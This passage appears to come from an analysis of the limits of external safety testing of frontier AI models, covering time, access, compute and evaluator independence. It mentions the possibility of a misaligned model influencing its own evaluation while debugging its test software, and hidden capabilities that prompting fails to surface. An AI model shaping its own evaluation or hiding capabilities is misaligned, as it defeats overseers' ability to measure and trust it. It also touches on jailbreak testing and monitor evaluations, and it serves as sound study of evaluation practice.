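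On AI research, Anthropic finds that the model is far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and it cites outside testing by METR (2026) as consistent with that finding. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It looked for evidence that AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic or would now do so. METR states that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

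### Limits of time, access and cost

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. That is enough time to run many tasks in parallel, but improving the help takes longer because a tester has to read one set of failures before designing the next attempt. If each attempt took 41 hours, as Astra's browser attack did in total, she could repeat this cycle only a handful of times. The UK AI Security Institute also ran short of time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow the model during long tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in its card that this limited the depth of the analysis.

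Developers' own staff work under time pressure too. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, points out that because time was short, Anthropic used the model to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic had acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

OpenAI says it addresses the time limit, at least for outside groups that look for jailbreaks, by working with the same groups across several launches so they don't start from nothing each time. It also continues testing after release and keeps a team ready to respond to new findings. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but it would not have helped with gpt-oss.

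An outside group's access limits how much it can help a model during testing. METR tested Opus 5.5 through an interface. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra and ran its capability tests with the production classifiers switched off, which removes two causes of underestimation. But in the blinded audit, training exposed Cedar after prompting had failed. An outside group that can't fine-tune has to rely on the developer's account of how much more capability fine-tuning would reveal.

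Outside testers with wider access might leak proprietary information, and supporting them takes up the time of people who know the system. The developer can reduce these problems by appointing a liaison, dividing duties among testers or letting outsiders run training jobs without seeing the weights. OpenAI points out that it already gives some groups more access than ordinary users get. Its outside jailbreak testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which made it easier to find weak points. That kind of access improves tests of the safeguards but does little to show what the model could do after more training.

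Independence is another difficulty. METR's agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, and METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Correcting factual errors benefits both Anthropic and readers, but readers can't tell from the published version what else changed.

Expert time may be the hardest constraint to remove. For two of Astra's four High-level biology tests, OpenAI had to recruit 31 scientists with doctorates to measure how well people do, and others to write the questions. Computing is also a constraint. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours on graphics processors, not counting the models that played the attacker. OpenAI says better automated attackers now find more weaknesses with the same amount of computing. Automated attackers work where a program can check for success,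 such as a stolen password, but judging a plan for a biological experiment still takes a specialist.

Developers may rely on opinion when models become too capable for the available tests to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of AI research capabilities rested primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. People who use a model every day may give a better estimate of its capabilities than an outdated benchmark. But they can report only on how it performs with the help they have tried giving it, so a survey can miss the same hidden capabilities as the tests it replaces.
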